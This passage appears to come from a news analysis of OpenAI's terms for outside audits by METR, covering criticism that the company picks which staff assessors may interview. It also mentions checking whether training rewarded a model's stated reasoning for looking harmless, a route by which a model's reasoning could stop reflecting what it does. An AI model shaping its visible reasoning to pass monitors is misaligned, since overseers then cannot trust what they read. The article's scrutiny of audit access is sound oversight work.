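OpenAI's plan has drawn sharper criticism. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, says OpenAI approves team members in many cases and decides which employees they speak to, which it argues an independent investigation would not allow. It also reports researchers' complaints that the assessors lack the "employee-like access" Altman had promised. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR's assessment will be narrower than METR had proposed. It calls these projects a first phase, to be followed by longer stays inside the company, and says access depends on what each evaluation needs.

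A company could seriously limit an audit by controlling interviews. In New Jersey, only the programmer's testimony revealed the breath-test machine's fuel-cell adjustment. An assessor who can speak only to employees the company chooses may never meet the person who knows about a similar adjustment.

Even so, OpenAI's terms could help an auditor check whether the company rewarded its model for stated reasoning that looked harmless. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and could check this if it can read the training code and reward settings for that run.
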